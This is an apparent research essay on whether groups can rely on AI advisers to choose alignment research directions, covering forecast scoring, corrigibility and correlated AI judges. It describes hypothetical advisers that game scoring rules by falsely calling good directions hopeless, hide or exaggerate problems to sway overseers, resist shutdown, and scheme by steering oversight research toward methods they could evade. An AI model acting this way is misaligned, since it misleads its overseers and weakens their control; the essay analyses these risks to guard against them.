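GPT-6 Astra had by far the best raw score, but mostly because it set strict thresholds that its experiments seldom passed, and rare events are easier to forecast. Claude Opus 5.5 improved slightly more on its own base rate. An adviser can therefore improve its Brier score without better judgment by choosing to forecast events whose outcomes are nearly certain.

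The rankings were less useful than the forecasts. Three AI auditors judged the finished experiments, and the model's top-ranked experiment was the one they valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had listed first did about as well, with the top-ranked experiment ahead by 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). Models tended to list the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order.

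They also tended to prefer experiments that were more likely to pass. First choices passed 47% of the time and last choices 29%. The less obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper passed less often, although they were at least as likely to be sound, valuable and new. A group that always funded the experiments most likely to pass would miss many of these less obvious ones.

All the value judgments in *rTaste* came from AI models that had seen the results, and two of the three auditors were also among the models Kanke was studying. The auditors caught 8 of 10 defects that another model had planted in finished experiments, which is encouraging evidence that they can spot errors but is little evidence of how well they judge what is worth doing.

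### Forecasts that decide what gets tried

It was clear in *rTaste* that all of the models' experiments would run, so the models had no incentive to understate any experiment's chances of success. By contrast, an adviser's forecasts affect which research direction a group pursues, and nobody can score its forecasts about the directions the group doesn't pursue.

Suppose the adviser knows that direction A has a 5% chance of success and direction B has a 50% chance. The group will pursue whichever direction the adviser rates higher, and will reward the adviser with 1 − (forecast − outcome)².

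| The adviser's forecasts | What the group pursues | Chance of success | Adviser's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5%, B 50% | B | 50% | 0.75 |
| A 5%, B 0% | A | 5% | 0.9525 |

The adviser earns more by calling B hopeless. The group then pursues A, which will probably fail, and the adviser gets credit for predicting the failure. If this happened a hundred times, about five of the chosen directions would succeed, as the adviser had said. Its record would look perfectly calibrated and would not show the false forecasts about B.

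With this reward, the adviser does best when the group pursues a direction with a predictable outcome. The adviser therefore benefits from steering the group towards failure whenever some worse direction is more likely to fail than the best one is to succeed. If the best direction has a 60% chance of success, for example, any direction with less than a 40% chance would give the adviser a higher reward. Ambitious research directions are especially exposed to this problem because they are rarely almost certain to succeed.

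This can happen even if the adviser does not intend to deceive anyone. If a developer trained a model on scored forecasts about directions the group had pursued, training would reinforce whatever pattern of answers had earned high scores, such as being too pessimistic about uncertain directions. Training on forecasts that did not influence what people did, such as predictions about other groups' experiments, would avoid this incentive. But the developer would then have to hope that the model's honesty and skill carried over to forecasts that do have influence.

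Rewarding several advisers for correcting one another doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she gives her true forecast for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

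This example is a small decision market, in which people bet on what would happen under each option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999, with bets on the rejected options cancelled. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that when bets are cancelled this way, people lack the incentive to be honest that an ordinary prediction market gives them.

### Choosing partly at random

The theory of decision markets has a remedy, but it is an awkward one. The group must choose at random, with every option having some chance, and must divide the adviser's score by the probability of the option it drew:

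reward = score for the chosen option / probability of choosing it

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions they know are unlikely to be marked. But if any question might be marked, and the less likely ones are worth more when they are, students do best to prepare equally for all of them.

In the example with A and B, suppose the group takes the direction with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. These probabilities cancel out, so the adviser's expected reward is the sum of its expected scores on both directions. An honest adviser can expect 0.75 + 0.9525 = 1.7025. An adviser that calls B hopeless can expect 0.5 + 0.9525 = 1.4525, because its badly wrong forecast about B now counts toward its reward.

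The random choice is necessary if the group wants honest forecasts about every option. Suppose two advisers disagree only about an option that the group will never take. Any given report would earn both advisers the same expected reward, so no way of rewarding them could make each strictly prefer its own honest answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends this result to a more general setting.

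For a research group, the remedy means sometimes spending years on a direction that everyone thinks is worse. In the example, the 10% lottery lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45.5%. The group could reduce this loss by taking the less favoured option only 1% of the time. But if it made four such decisions a year, it would draw that option about once in 25 years. When it did, it would multiply the adviser's score by 100, so one unusual result could outweigh the rest of the adviser's record. A developer would struggle to train a model on rewards that vary this much.

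The group would also have to pursue whichever direction the lottery picks. A research leader who draws one that looks hopeless will be tempted to draw again, and an adviser that expects a redraw has no reason to be honest about such directions. The lottery covers only the options on the list, so it doesn't help with directions that nobody proposed.

Small experiments don't need a lottery, because a group can often afford to run all of them. In *rTaste*, five experiments cost between $15 and $24 on average, including the calls to the model that proposed them. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests another way to avoid the lottery: asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences. A research group might run a short pilot of every candidate direction, score the adviser on its forecasts of the pilots, and then choose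 freely. This gives the adviser a reason to be honest about the pilots, but the group must still work out what a good pilot implies about a five-year direction.

The group could also ask only which direction is best, instead of seeking an honest forecast for every direction. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that it can then reward a single adviser so that the adviser earns the most by recommending the best direction. The simplest version gives the adviser a share of whatever the project earns. A slightly more elaborate one, which follows their general recipe, also gets an honest forecast for the recommended direction. An adviser that states probability p receives 2p − p² if the project succeeds and loses p² if it fails. An honest adviser's expected reward is then the square of the true chance of success, which is 0.25 for B and 0.0025 for A, so the adviser does best by recommending B and saying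 50%.

This removes the incentive to steer towards failure, and the group can always follow the advice. But the group learns nothing reliable about the directions it turned down, and it cannot reward anyone until the recommended one finishes. The result also depends on the adviser caring only about the reward. An adviser that wanted the group to pursue a particular direction, or to avoid a particular kind of oversight research, could accept a lower reward and recommend accordingly.

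### Forecasts over several years

AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, compares them with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench uses questions taken from prediction markets or generated automatically from databases, and models answer them before anyone knows the outcome.

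Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that most of those had short horizons. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but both points are fair, and the one about horizons matters more for choosing a research agenda.

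A comparison with people who are still competing gives a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points.

These results mostly concern questions like who will win an election. A group choosing a research direction needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely interpretability is to produce a working monitor if ten more people join the team. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

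The little evidence on forecasts over several years comes from people. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about long-term risks, including risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. So expertise in a subject gave no clear advantage, even over about three years. The models that now match superforecasters are too new to have a comparable record.

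In the meantime, people can check whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten logical rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. To measure how badly a model broke a rule, the paper calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts.

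The earlier pilot example shows how such a check could work for research. An adviser gives a direction a 20% chance of success. It expects an encouraging pilot with probability 48%, and says it would then raise its forecast to 25%. To be consistent, its forecast after a discouraging pilot must be about 15%, since 0.48 × 25% + 0.52 × 15.4% = 20%. If it says that a discouraging pilot would leave its forecast at 20%, its forecasts are inconsistent. The group can discover this in a few minutes, and might reasonably conclude that the adviser hasn't thought about what the pilot would show.

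For models available in 2024, consistency was a fairly good sign of accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, some consistency checks, including one on conditional probabilities, correlated above 0.9 with the Brier score on questions that had since resolved. Other checks were poor guides to accuracy. The questions resolved within a few months, so the link may be weaker over several years. The team has published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will eventually help to test whether the link holds over longer periods.

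It is easier to make forecasts look consistent than to make them accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and they didn't become more accurate. Training a model to pass consistency checks would probably make those checks less informative.

A consistent adviser can also be wrong about everything. Ruth, who gives all ten directions 20%, never contradicts herself, and neither does the adviser that rates A at 5% and B at 0% to get a better score. Consistency checks can expose careless forecasts, but they can't detect an adviser with a coherent but mistaken view of which research matters, or one that has learned to understate the prospects of certain directions.

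### Deciding what counts as success

All of these methods need someone to define success, and small changes in the definition can reverse the result. In *rTaste*, four sets of proposals for one paper included much the same experiment, which tested whether a model's own prediction errors did more harm than random errors of the same size. The AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the experiments passed with a threshold of a 5 percentage point difference, but the fourth had a threshold of 8 points and failed.

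The reviewers found that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds had still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. They judged the evidence inconclusive in 20% of those that passed.

The problem is worse for whole research directions. Suppose a group asks for the probability that the complete decomposition of neural networks will succeed by 2031. Researchers might fail to decompose any large model completely, but build tools that every developer uses to catch deception. Or they might meet the technical goal and find that it makes nobody safer. An adviser could give 5% under one definition of success and 40% under another without contradiction. If the group left the definition open, it could argue in 2031 that either forecast had been right.

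A group can write down several definitions of success in advance and ask for a forecast on each. It could ask whether another laboratory will use the tools, whether they will catch a planted problem in a new model, and whether they will influence a decision about releasing a model. These outcomes are easier to score than "success", but the group still has to decide how much each is worth, because scoring rules only measure how good the probabilities are. A direction with a 10% chance of preventing a serious failure may deserve more effort than one with an 80% chance of a small improvement.

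Even when success is clearly defined, a forecast of it doesn't show whether the group's own people are needed. Suppose one direction has an 80% chance of success with the group's help and 75% without it, because several other laboratories are already working on it. Another has a 20% chance with the group's help and 2% without. If both successes would be equally valuable, the group should choose the second direction, where its help adds 18 percentage points instead of 5. An adviser therefore has to forecast what would happen in each direction with and without the group's help, but the group will observe only one of those two outcomes for each direction.

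## What corrigibility secures and what it leaves open

A research group that can't tell whether an adviser's judgment is good might still use the advice safely if it could find and undo the adviser's mistakes. A corrigible adviser would help with both. Expert agreement, track records and forecasts are attempts to measure judgment, whereas corrigibility is meant to limit the damage when judgment fails.

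### What a corrigible adviser would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

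The requirements for corrigibility were written for systems that act in the world, but they also apply to an adviser that only recommends research directions. The adviser would have to disclose its doubts and the best case for rival directions, since leaving them out could mislead the group it advises. If it noticed that people had stopped scoring its forecasts, it would tell them. It would also let the group overrule it, though it could say that it disagreed.

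It is difficult to give a system reasons to behave this way. Suppose an adviser gets 10 points if a group follows its recommendation, and then finds a serious problem with the recommendation. The probability that the group reverses its decision is 10% if the adviser hides the problem, 50% if it discloses the problem and 90% if it exaggerates the problem. Hiding or exaggerating takes effort, so the adviser loses a point for doing either if the group sticks with the recommendation. The adviser's expected score depends on how many points it gets when the group reverses its decision.

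| Points if the group reverses | Hide the problem | Disclose it | Exaggerate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 18.9 |

The adviser does best by being honest only if it values being overruled about as much as being followed. Here, being overruled can be worth anywhere from 7.75 to 10.25 points, but the range shrinks to exactly 10 as hiding and exaggerating become effortless. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for a system with a shutdown button. Such a system has a reason to prevent people from pressing the button if it values shutdown too little, and to make them press it if it values shutdown too much.

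One proposed fix is to compensate the system for being shut down, so that it expects the same value either way. Soares and colleagues show that this creates a new problem. Suppose one research direction is certain to be worth 6, while a long shot has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worthless. An adviser compensated this way would do best by recommending the long shot and getting the group to abandon it whenever it was failing. The group would then keep the long shot only when it was worth 10, so the adviser's compensation when the group abandoned it would also be 10.

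In 2015, no proposal met all of the paper's conditions for a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026) has since proposed a design that meets them all, using five separate parts. But a proof about such a design doesn't automatically apply to today's language models, because developers shape these models through training and don't write out the models' goals as a formula.

Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right system, keep him informed, help him make better decisions and leave him in effective control. In his account, a system turns off when someone presses the button because its overseer wants it to at that moment, so it doesn't need delicately balanced incentives. He argues that a capable system could easily predict that people don't want it to mislead them. A research adviser of this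 kind would volunteer its doubts because the group would want to hear them.

Christiano also warns against a system that accepts correction only because this serves a long-term goal it shares with its overseer, since a slight difference over the goal could turn them into adversaries. This danger applies to research advice, because an adviser that badly wants alignment research to succeed will form its own view of which research is vital. If it accepts correction only as a means to success, it has a reason to resist when the group decides to drop research it considers vital.

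Harms (2024), in *CAST*, proposes avoiding this by making corrigibility the system's only goal. He thinks a single, fairly simple property underlies obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be modified. A developer could still ask the system to be helpful or to do good research, but it would treat these as instructions that people could withdraw. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, apply the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products.

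Christiano argues that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences would make it corrigible, and Harms disagrees. Research advice gives some reason to side with Harms, because an adviser trained on research leaders' ratings could learn to leave out its doubts if the leaders rated confident recommendations higher.

Another definition of corrigibility, from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), is following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. All advice is influence, so how far an adviser may go in persuading people depends on what counts as inappropriate. An adviser can legitimately change what a group believes about a research direction by presenting evidence. It shouldn't try to change what the group wants, for example by flattering the leaders who favour its choice, or by repeatedly bringing up one direction's setbacks until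 people lose patience with it. That would be manipulation even if the group was later glad to have changed its mind.

### How correction could stand in for checking

The case for relying on corrigibility is that people don't need to check a decision as thoroughly if they can easily undo it, as they can when debugging a program. They could treat a research direction similarly if the AI adviser told them what would count as a bad sign, left them free to judge the evidence, and didn't resist when they changed course.

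Relying on corrigibility has some advantages over measuring judgment. The group doesn't have to wait years for a track record, because it can correct the first decision. The adviser is also free to disagree with experts, whereas disagreement would count against it in a test of agreement. And a corrigible adviser wouldn't call a promising direction hopeless to steer the group towards a predictable failure, even if the scoring rule rewarded it.

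A corrigible adviser could also look for recommendations that are easier to undo. It might suggest that a group cut its interpretability team to two people and keep a working copy of the tools, rather than disband the team, so the group could restart the work within weeks. But an adviser that always preferred reversible choices would undervalue research that needs a firm commitment, such as a long training run or a team hired for several years.

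### How much faster reversal is worth

A simple model shows how much this protection is worth:

expected loss = chance of error × monthly cost × (months to notice + months to reverse)

Let the monthly cost of pursuing the wrong direction be 1, so that a loss of 12 is equivalent to a wasted year.

| Chance of error | Months to notice | Months to reverse | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 12 | 10.8 |
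| 30% | 24 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 12 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 24 | 12 | 7.2 |

If an adviser is wrong 30% of the time, and each mistake takes two years to notice and another year to reverse, the expected loss is 10.8 months per decision. Cutting the reversal time to a month lowers the loss to 7.5 months, and also halving the time to notice lowers it to 3.9. If reversal were instant but mistakes still took two years to notice, the loss would be 7.2 months. Reducing the error rate to 20% would give the same loss even if reversal still took a year, so in this example a moderate improvement in judgment helps as much as making every decision instantly reversible.

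Eleven months is also a generous estimate of how much delay corrigibility would remove, because an adviser's resistance is only one of the things that slow a reversal. The group may have to hire people back, update old tools and persuade the leaders who championed the original decision. A corrigible adviser could help with some of this, but most of the delay would have little to do with the adviser.

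Corrigibility shortens the time to notice a mistake only if the adviser recognises the mistake and reports it, and an adviser that is willing to report its mistakes may still be bad at recognising them. Suppose reversal takes a month, and the adviser recognises half of its mistakes after six months while people find the rest after 24. The expected loss is then 4.8. If the adviser recognises only one mistake in five, the loss is 6.4, and if it never recognises any, the loss is back at 7.5.

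The worst case is again that everyone drops a good direction. If nobody notices the mistake for ten years, a 30% chance of error gives an expected loss of 36 over that time, no matter how quickly the group could have reversed the decision.

The model also assumes that a mistake does the same amount of harm every month. That is reasonable when a group is wasting its time on a dead end, but some mistakes do most of their damage at once. If a group neglects the research that would have revealed a dangerous flaw in a future system, the harm could be small for years and then enormous when a developer deploys the system. Holtman (2019) points out that a corrigible system won't resist people who fix a flaw after they discover it, but that people might not survive the discovery. Holtman therefore wants developers to also make a system's original goals as safe as possible, and to treat corrigibility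 as one layer of protection among several.

People can also make things worse by overruling good advice. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two directions 70% of the time, and people later reverse 60% of its mistakes but also 20% of its good choices. They end up with the better direction 74% of the time, a small improvement on the adviser alone. If they reverse 30% of its good choices instead, the figure falls to 67%, which is worse than if they had never intervened. A corrigible adviser accepts both kinds of reversal. The researchers in TASTE agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so there is little reason to assume that their corrections would usually help.

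### Willing to be corrected, but wrong

An AI adviser that is corrigible and isn't scheming can still be wrong. It can disclose every doubt it has and still leave out the most important problem because it hasn't thought of that problem. If the group asks how confident it is, its answer will be honest but overconfident.

The kind of adviser Harms proposes might also leave out something it does know. Its only goal is to keep people able to correct it, so it doesn't have the success of alignment research as a separate goal. If a group asked it to rank five directions, it might rank them carefully without mentioning a sixth that it knows is better. The group could instruct it to suggest alternatives, but people can't write an instruction for every useful thing an adviser might volunteer.

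Alignment research may need models with discretion as well as corrigibility. Principles such as "don't deceive users" are general, and applying them to unforeseen cases takes judgment that the principles don't supply. People can more easily delegate testing whether a model broke a clear rule than deciding what should count as misbehaviour, because they have no independent standard for checking the second. On this argument, people could trust a model with such work without first verifying that it was aligned, provided it could apply incomplete rules, handle unusual cases predictably and remain corrigible.

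The argument is right that alignment research requires discretion. Choosing a research agenda requires it even more clearly than defining misbehaviour does, because hardly any rules determine which direction deserves more people. But the argument's conditions for trusting a model, that it be predictable and corrigible, are too weak. An adviser could handle unusual cases predictably but badly, such as by always dismissing ideas that lack an established benchmark. People would also have to test whether the model met these conditions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards.

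Discretion is also hard to reconcile with the obedience and caution that Harms wants. The group could reduce the conflict by letting the adviser decide what to bring up but not what to do about it. The adviser would still have a lot of influence through the options it presents.

### The Basin of Good Deference

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers what AI systems would need besides corrigibility before people could defer to them fully. By full deference he means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building more capable and better-aligned successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. This work goes far beyond advising on a research agenda, but it would include choosing research directions.

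His proposal extends an idea from Christiano, who argued that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". A system that is only approximately corrigible still knows that its overseers want it to be more corrigible, so it helps them make it so. Developers wouldn't have to get corrigibility exactly right the first time. Harms made a similar argument in 2024 but has since become more doubtful. Fixing a small flaw in a system's corrigibility might require a completely different design, and developers could run out of visible flaws to correct long before the system was safe.

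Greenblatt thinks corrigibility alone wouldn't be enough, because a system that people fully defer to must also manage the situation well. He says AI systems are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so without causing a catastrophe. Wisdom, as he uses the term, includes good judgment in areas where feedback is poor or absent. Choosing research directions is one of those areas, and he notes that AI systems with worse judgment could waste a large fraction of their resources on the wrong directions.

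He suggests aiming for systems that match top human experts in safety research, including in strategic judgment and in thinking of important considerations. He would defer to systems that are only slightly more capable than the task requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. He admits that nobody really knows what level of alignment and judgment would be enough.

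Greenblatt thinks AI systems would probably be good enough if their judgment were comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares, who have very different views. He mostly rejects the objection that top experts can't all have good judgment because they disagree with each other. Mistakes of judgment might make the work about five times slower, but he expects new evidence to settle many disagreements, and AI systems to have enough labour to pursue many strategies at once.

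That answer is reasonable for the situation he has in mind, where huge numbers of AI systems work much faster than people. It is less reassuring for ten researchers taking advice from a model today. If poor judgment made their work five times slower, a two-year project would take ten years, and they couldn't make up the time by trying everything in parallel.

Greenblatt says it is unclear how the basin works, how easily developers could get a system into it, or whether it exists at all, though he feels "pretty confident that something like this is real". He guesses that if deference started well, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a modest lead over competitors, such as a month. He puts a question mark after that figure, and it assumes a good start, which is the hard part. He also sets scheming aside for most of the essay and assumes that developers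 deal with it separately.

His view of where the risk comes from supports treating competence and corrigibility as separate problems. He thinks that if developers carry on as they are, somewhat more of the risk comes from AI systems that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk would come from scheming. So a developer could largely solve one of these problems and still face most of the risk.

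People also don't have to hand everything over at once. Greenblatt suggests that if AI systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until later systems were good enough to make them. Similarly, a group could let AI systems run research projects while people decided which directions to fund. To find out when a system was ready to take on more decisions, people could test it on safety organisations' unpublished research, much as Kirgis and colleagues did with two unpublished papers, though the test would be only as reliable as the research used.

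Greenblatt also identifies a commercial problem with honest advice. An adviser with good judgment might tell an AI company that it was being reckless, and the company might then train the adviser not to say such things. Corrigibility would not prevent this, because a corrigible adviser would accept the training. The advice a group gets from a corrigible adviser therefore depends on who is entitled to correct the adviser and what they want to hear.

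### Advice to stop overseeing the adviser

The hardest recommendation to handle would be to drop research on corrigibility or on overseeing AI systems. If that advice is wrong, following it makes mistakes harder to discover, including the mistake of dropping the research. But the advice could also be good, since some oversight methods don't work and several laboratories may be duplicating the same effort.

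Suppose the group would notice a mistaken recommendation after 12 months if oversight research continued, and after 36 months if it did not. If reversing a mistake takes another month and each recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong, then in the model of expected loss, stopping the research raises the expected loss on each later recommendation from 3.9 months to 11.1. Over ten recommendations, the extra loss is 72 months, equivalent to six years of work in a wrong direction. An adviser that compared oversight research with the alternatives only by the papers they would produce would not count this loss.

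The advice is also some evidence about the adviser. Suppose the group thinks there is a 2% chance that its adviser is scheming. Suppose also that an honest adviser would recommend cutting oversight research in 10% of cases and a scheming one in 60%. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation to cut it raises the chance of scheming to about 11%. The adviser is still probably honest, but the group has much more reason to investigate before acting. A clever schemer would anticipate this and might give less suspicious advice, such as continuing oversight research but shifting it towards methods the schemer could evade.

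A corrigible adviser could also give biased advice on this question. Soares and colleagues prove that a system with the kind of compensation described above wouldn't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the systems it builds obey shutdown commands. A research adviser designed this way would give up oversight research for the smallest gain elsewhere. But an adviser told to protect oversight above everything else might spend the whole budget repeatedly checking that people could shut it down. An adviser whose only goal was corrigibility would probably also recommend too much research on corrigibility.

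Confidence that an adviser leans one way or the other has to rest on evidence about its disposition, separate from the quality of its advice. That evidence is thin for Harms's proposal. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, has followed it. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at the same research institute as Harms, doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early attempt. Research on corrigibility could help settle this, so a group that dropped it on an adviser's recommendation would give up its best chance of learning whether it should have trusted the adviser.

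A group could reasonably use the adviser's evidence on these questions but give no weight to its overall recommendation. The group could check whether an oversight method failed in the experiments the adviser cites, then leave the decision to people who had formed their own view before reading the advice. They would sometimes keep funding oversight research that should have ended. In the example above, that mistake would be worth accepting unless the alternative was very valuable.

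Much alignment research affects how the adviser itself is overseen. For example, the old and new agendas of Anthropic's interpretability team were both ways of inspecting Claude, so if the team had asked Claude whether to switch, it would have been asking for advice on how people should oversee Claude. A group that ignored AI recommendations on every such question would have to make many of its most important decisions without them. A narrower rule would be to ignore them only when the adviser proposed giving up a way of catching its mistakes before a tested replacement was in place. People should then judge for themselves whether the replacement was good enough, rather than leave that to the adviser.

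## Spreading bets and breaking the judgment into smaller ones

A research group that can't check an adviser's verdict can at least rely on it less. The group can spread its work over several directions, so that one bad verdict doesn't waste all its effort. It can also break the question into smaller ones that people are better at judging.

### Five directions and what they share

Suppose a group pursues five research directions, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on what the five have in common.

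| What the directions share | Calculation | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they succeed or fail independently | 1 − 0.8⁵ | 67% |
| An assumption that holds half the time, with each direction succeeding 40% of the time if it holds and never otherwise | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) | 46% |
| Everything, so they stand or fall together | 0.2 | 20% |

In each of the three cases, one direction succeeds on average. Spreading effort makes complete failure less likely, though it doesn't raise that average. This matters most when one success would be enough, for example if the group needs just one dependable way to catch a deceptive model.

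Shared assumptions are easy to overlook. Five projects on monitoring models' written reasoning could have different teams, methods and benchmarks, yet all would fail if models stopped writing their reasoning down. Before accepting a list of recommendations, the group can ask which single assumption, if false, would cause the most projects to fail. People can often answer this by reading the proposals, which is easier than judging whether each direction will succeed.

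### A reserve for directions the adviser would drop

An adviser with a strong view of the future will tend to recommend directions that fit it. Suppose its five favourites all depend on the assumption in the example. It would drop several other directions because each has only a 10% chance of success, though these don't depend on the assumption or on each other. The group can give some of its five places to them instead.

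| Places reserved for dropped directions | Average number of successes | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 41% |

Reserving two places gives the best chance of at least one success, but it lowers the average number of successes by a fifth. The exact number matters little, since anything from one to four places is better than none. The first reserved place is worth having even if the dropped direction has only a 5% chance of success. But if the favourites were independent, that place would lower the chance of at least one success from 67% to 63%. Reserving places is therefore worthwhile mainly when the favourites share a weakness or the adviser underestimates the directions it drops.

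The reserve also helps show whether the adviser is too pessimistic. Suppose dropped directions really succeed 25% of the time, and the group decides to call the adviser too pessimistic if at least 5 out of 20 succeed. The group would catch the error 59% of the time, and would wrongly call an accurate adviser too pessimistic 4% of the time. But with two reserved places, trying 20 directions takes ten rounds, each of which may last years.

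The group also has to decide how to choose directions for the reserved places. Drawing them by lot from the dropped list gives each direction a known chance of being picked, which the scoring rules for honest forecasts require. It also sacrifices less than letting a lottery decide the whole budget. Researchers who disagree with the adviser would probably pick better directions, but the group would learn less from their picks about the rest of the list.

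Some groups have too few people to spread across several directions. Suppose ten people working on one direction would have a 30% chance of success. Splitting into pairs to work on five independent directions would improve their odds only if each pair had at least a 7% chance. If each pair had a 4% chance, the chance of any success would fall to 18%. Such low odds are likely when a direction needs specialised tools or a long training run. Piloting all five and continuing only the most promising wouldn't help much, because pilots are weak evidence. A small group may do better to concentrate on one direction that others neglect, which would at least keep the field as a whole spread out, unless every group takes the same advice.

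### What several advisers add

A group could consult several AI advisers and act on what they agree on. Suppose three advisers each pick the better of two research directions 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a direction that all three prefer is the better one 93% of the time. If they always give the same answer, the figure stays at 70%.

Leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for correlated decisions, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If the three advisers' errors were equally correlated, a unanimous recommendation would be right about 75% of the time in a simple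 model where they either all give one answer or err independently.

Larger panels barely help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same skill would almost never all be wrong together. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that even 32 models were worth only about two independent votes on similar questions.

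Copies of a single model do worse still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that ten copies of a small Llama model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were hardly better. The paper attributes part of the problem to training on human preferences, which pushes a model towards one kind of approved answer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80. The test questions were about common misconceptions, which models trained on the same text are especially likely to share, so the figures may be too pessimistic for other subjects.

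Forecasting is closer to research advice, and the correlations between models' errors look even higher there. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

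A group can do a little better by choosing advisers that differ from one another. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which raised their worth from about 1.6 independent forecasters to 2.1 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Mixing two model families gave about 2.2. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the weaker models made many more errors, which limited the benefit of their independence.

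All of these tests used questions with known answers, which research agendas lack, but models' open-ended work also shows some signs of overlap. Models in Kanke's study sometimes proposed much the same experiment. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a system suggested a direction to each of 24 researchers, and in two cases a pair of researchers received nearly the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models' answers to open-ended questions were 71% to 82% similar on average, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study never measured how similar people's answers would be.

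A panel of AI advisers is probably more useful for finding disagreements than for counting votes. The group could ask each adviser to list promising directions under a different assumption: that models will keep writing down their reasoning, that they will stop, or that future models will recognise every test. A direction on all three lists doesn't depend on which assumption is right, while choosing one that is on only a single list means betting on that list's assumption. This helps only partly, because an adviser arguing from an unfamiliar assumption still has the gaps in knowledge left by its training.

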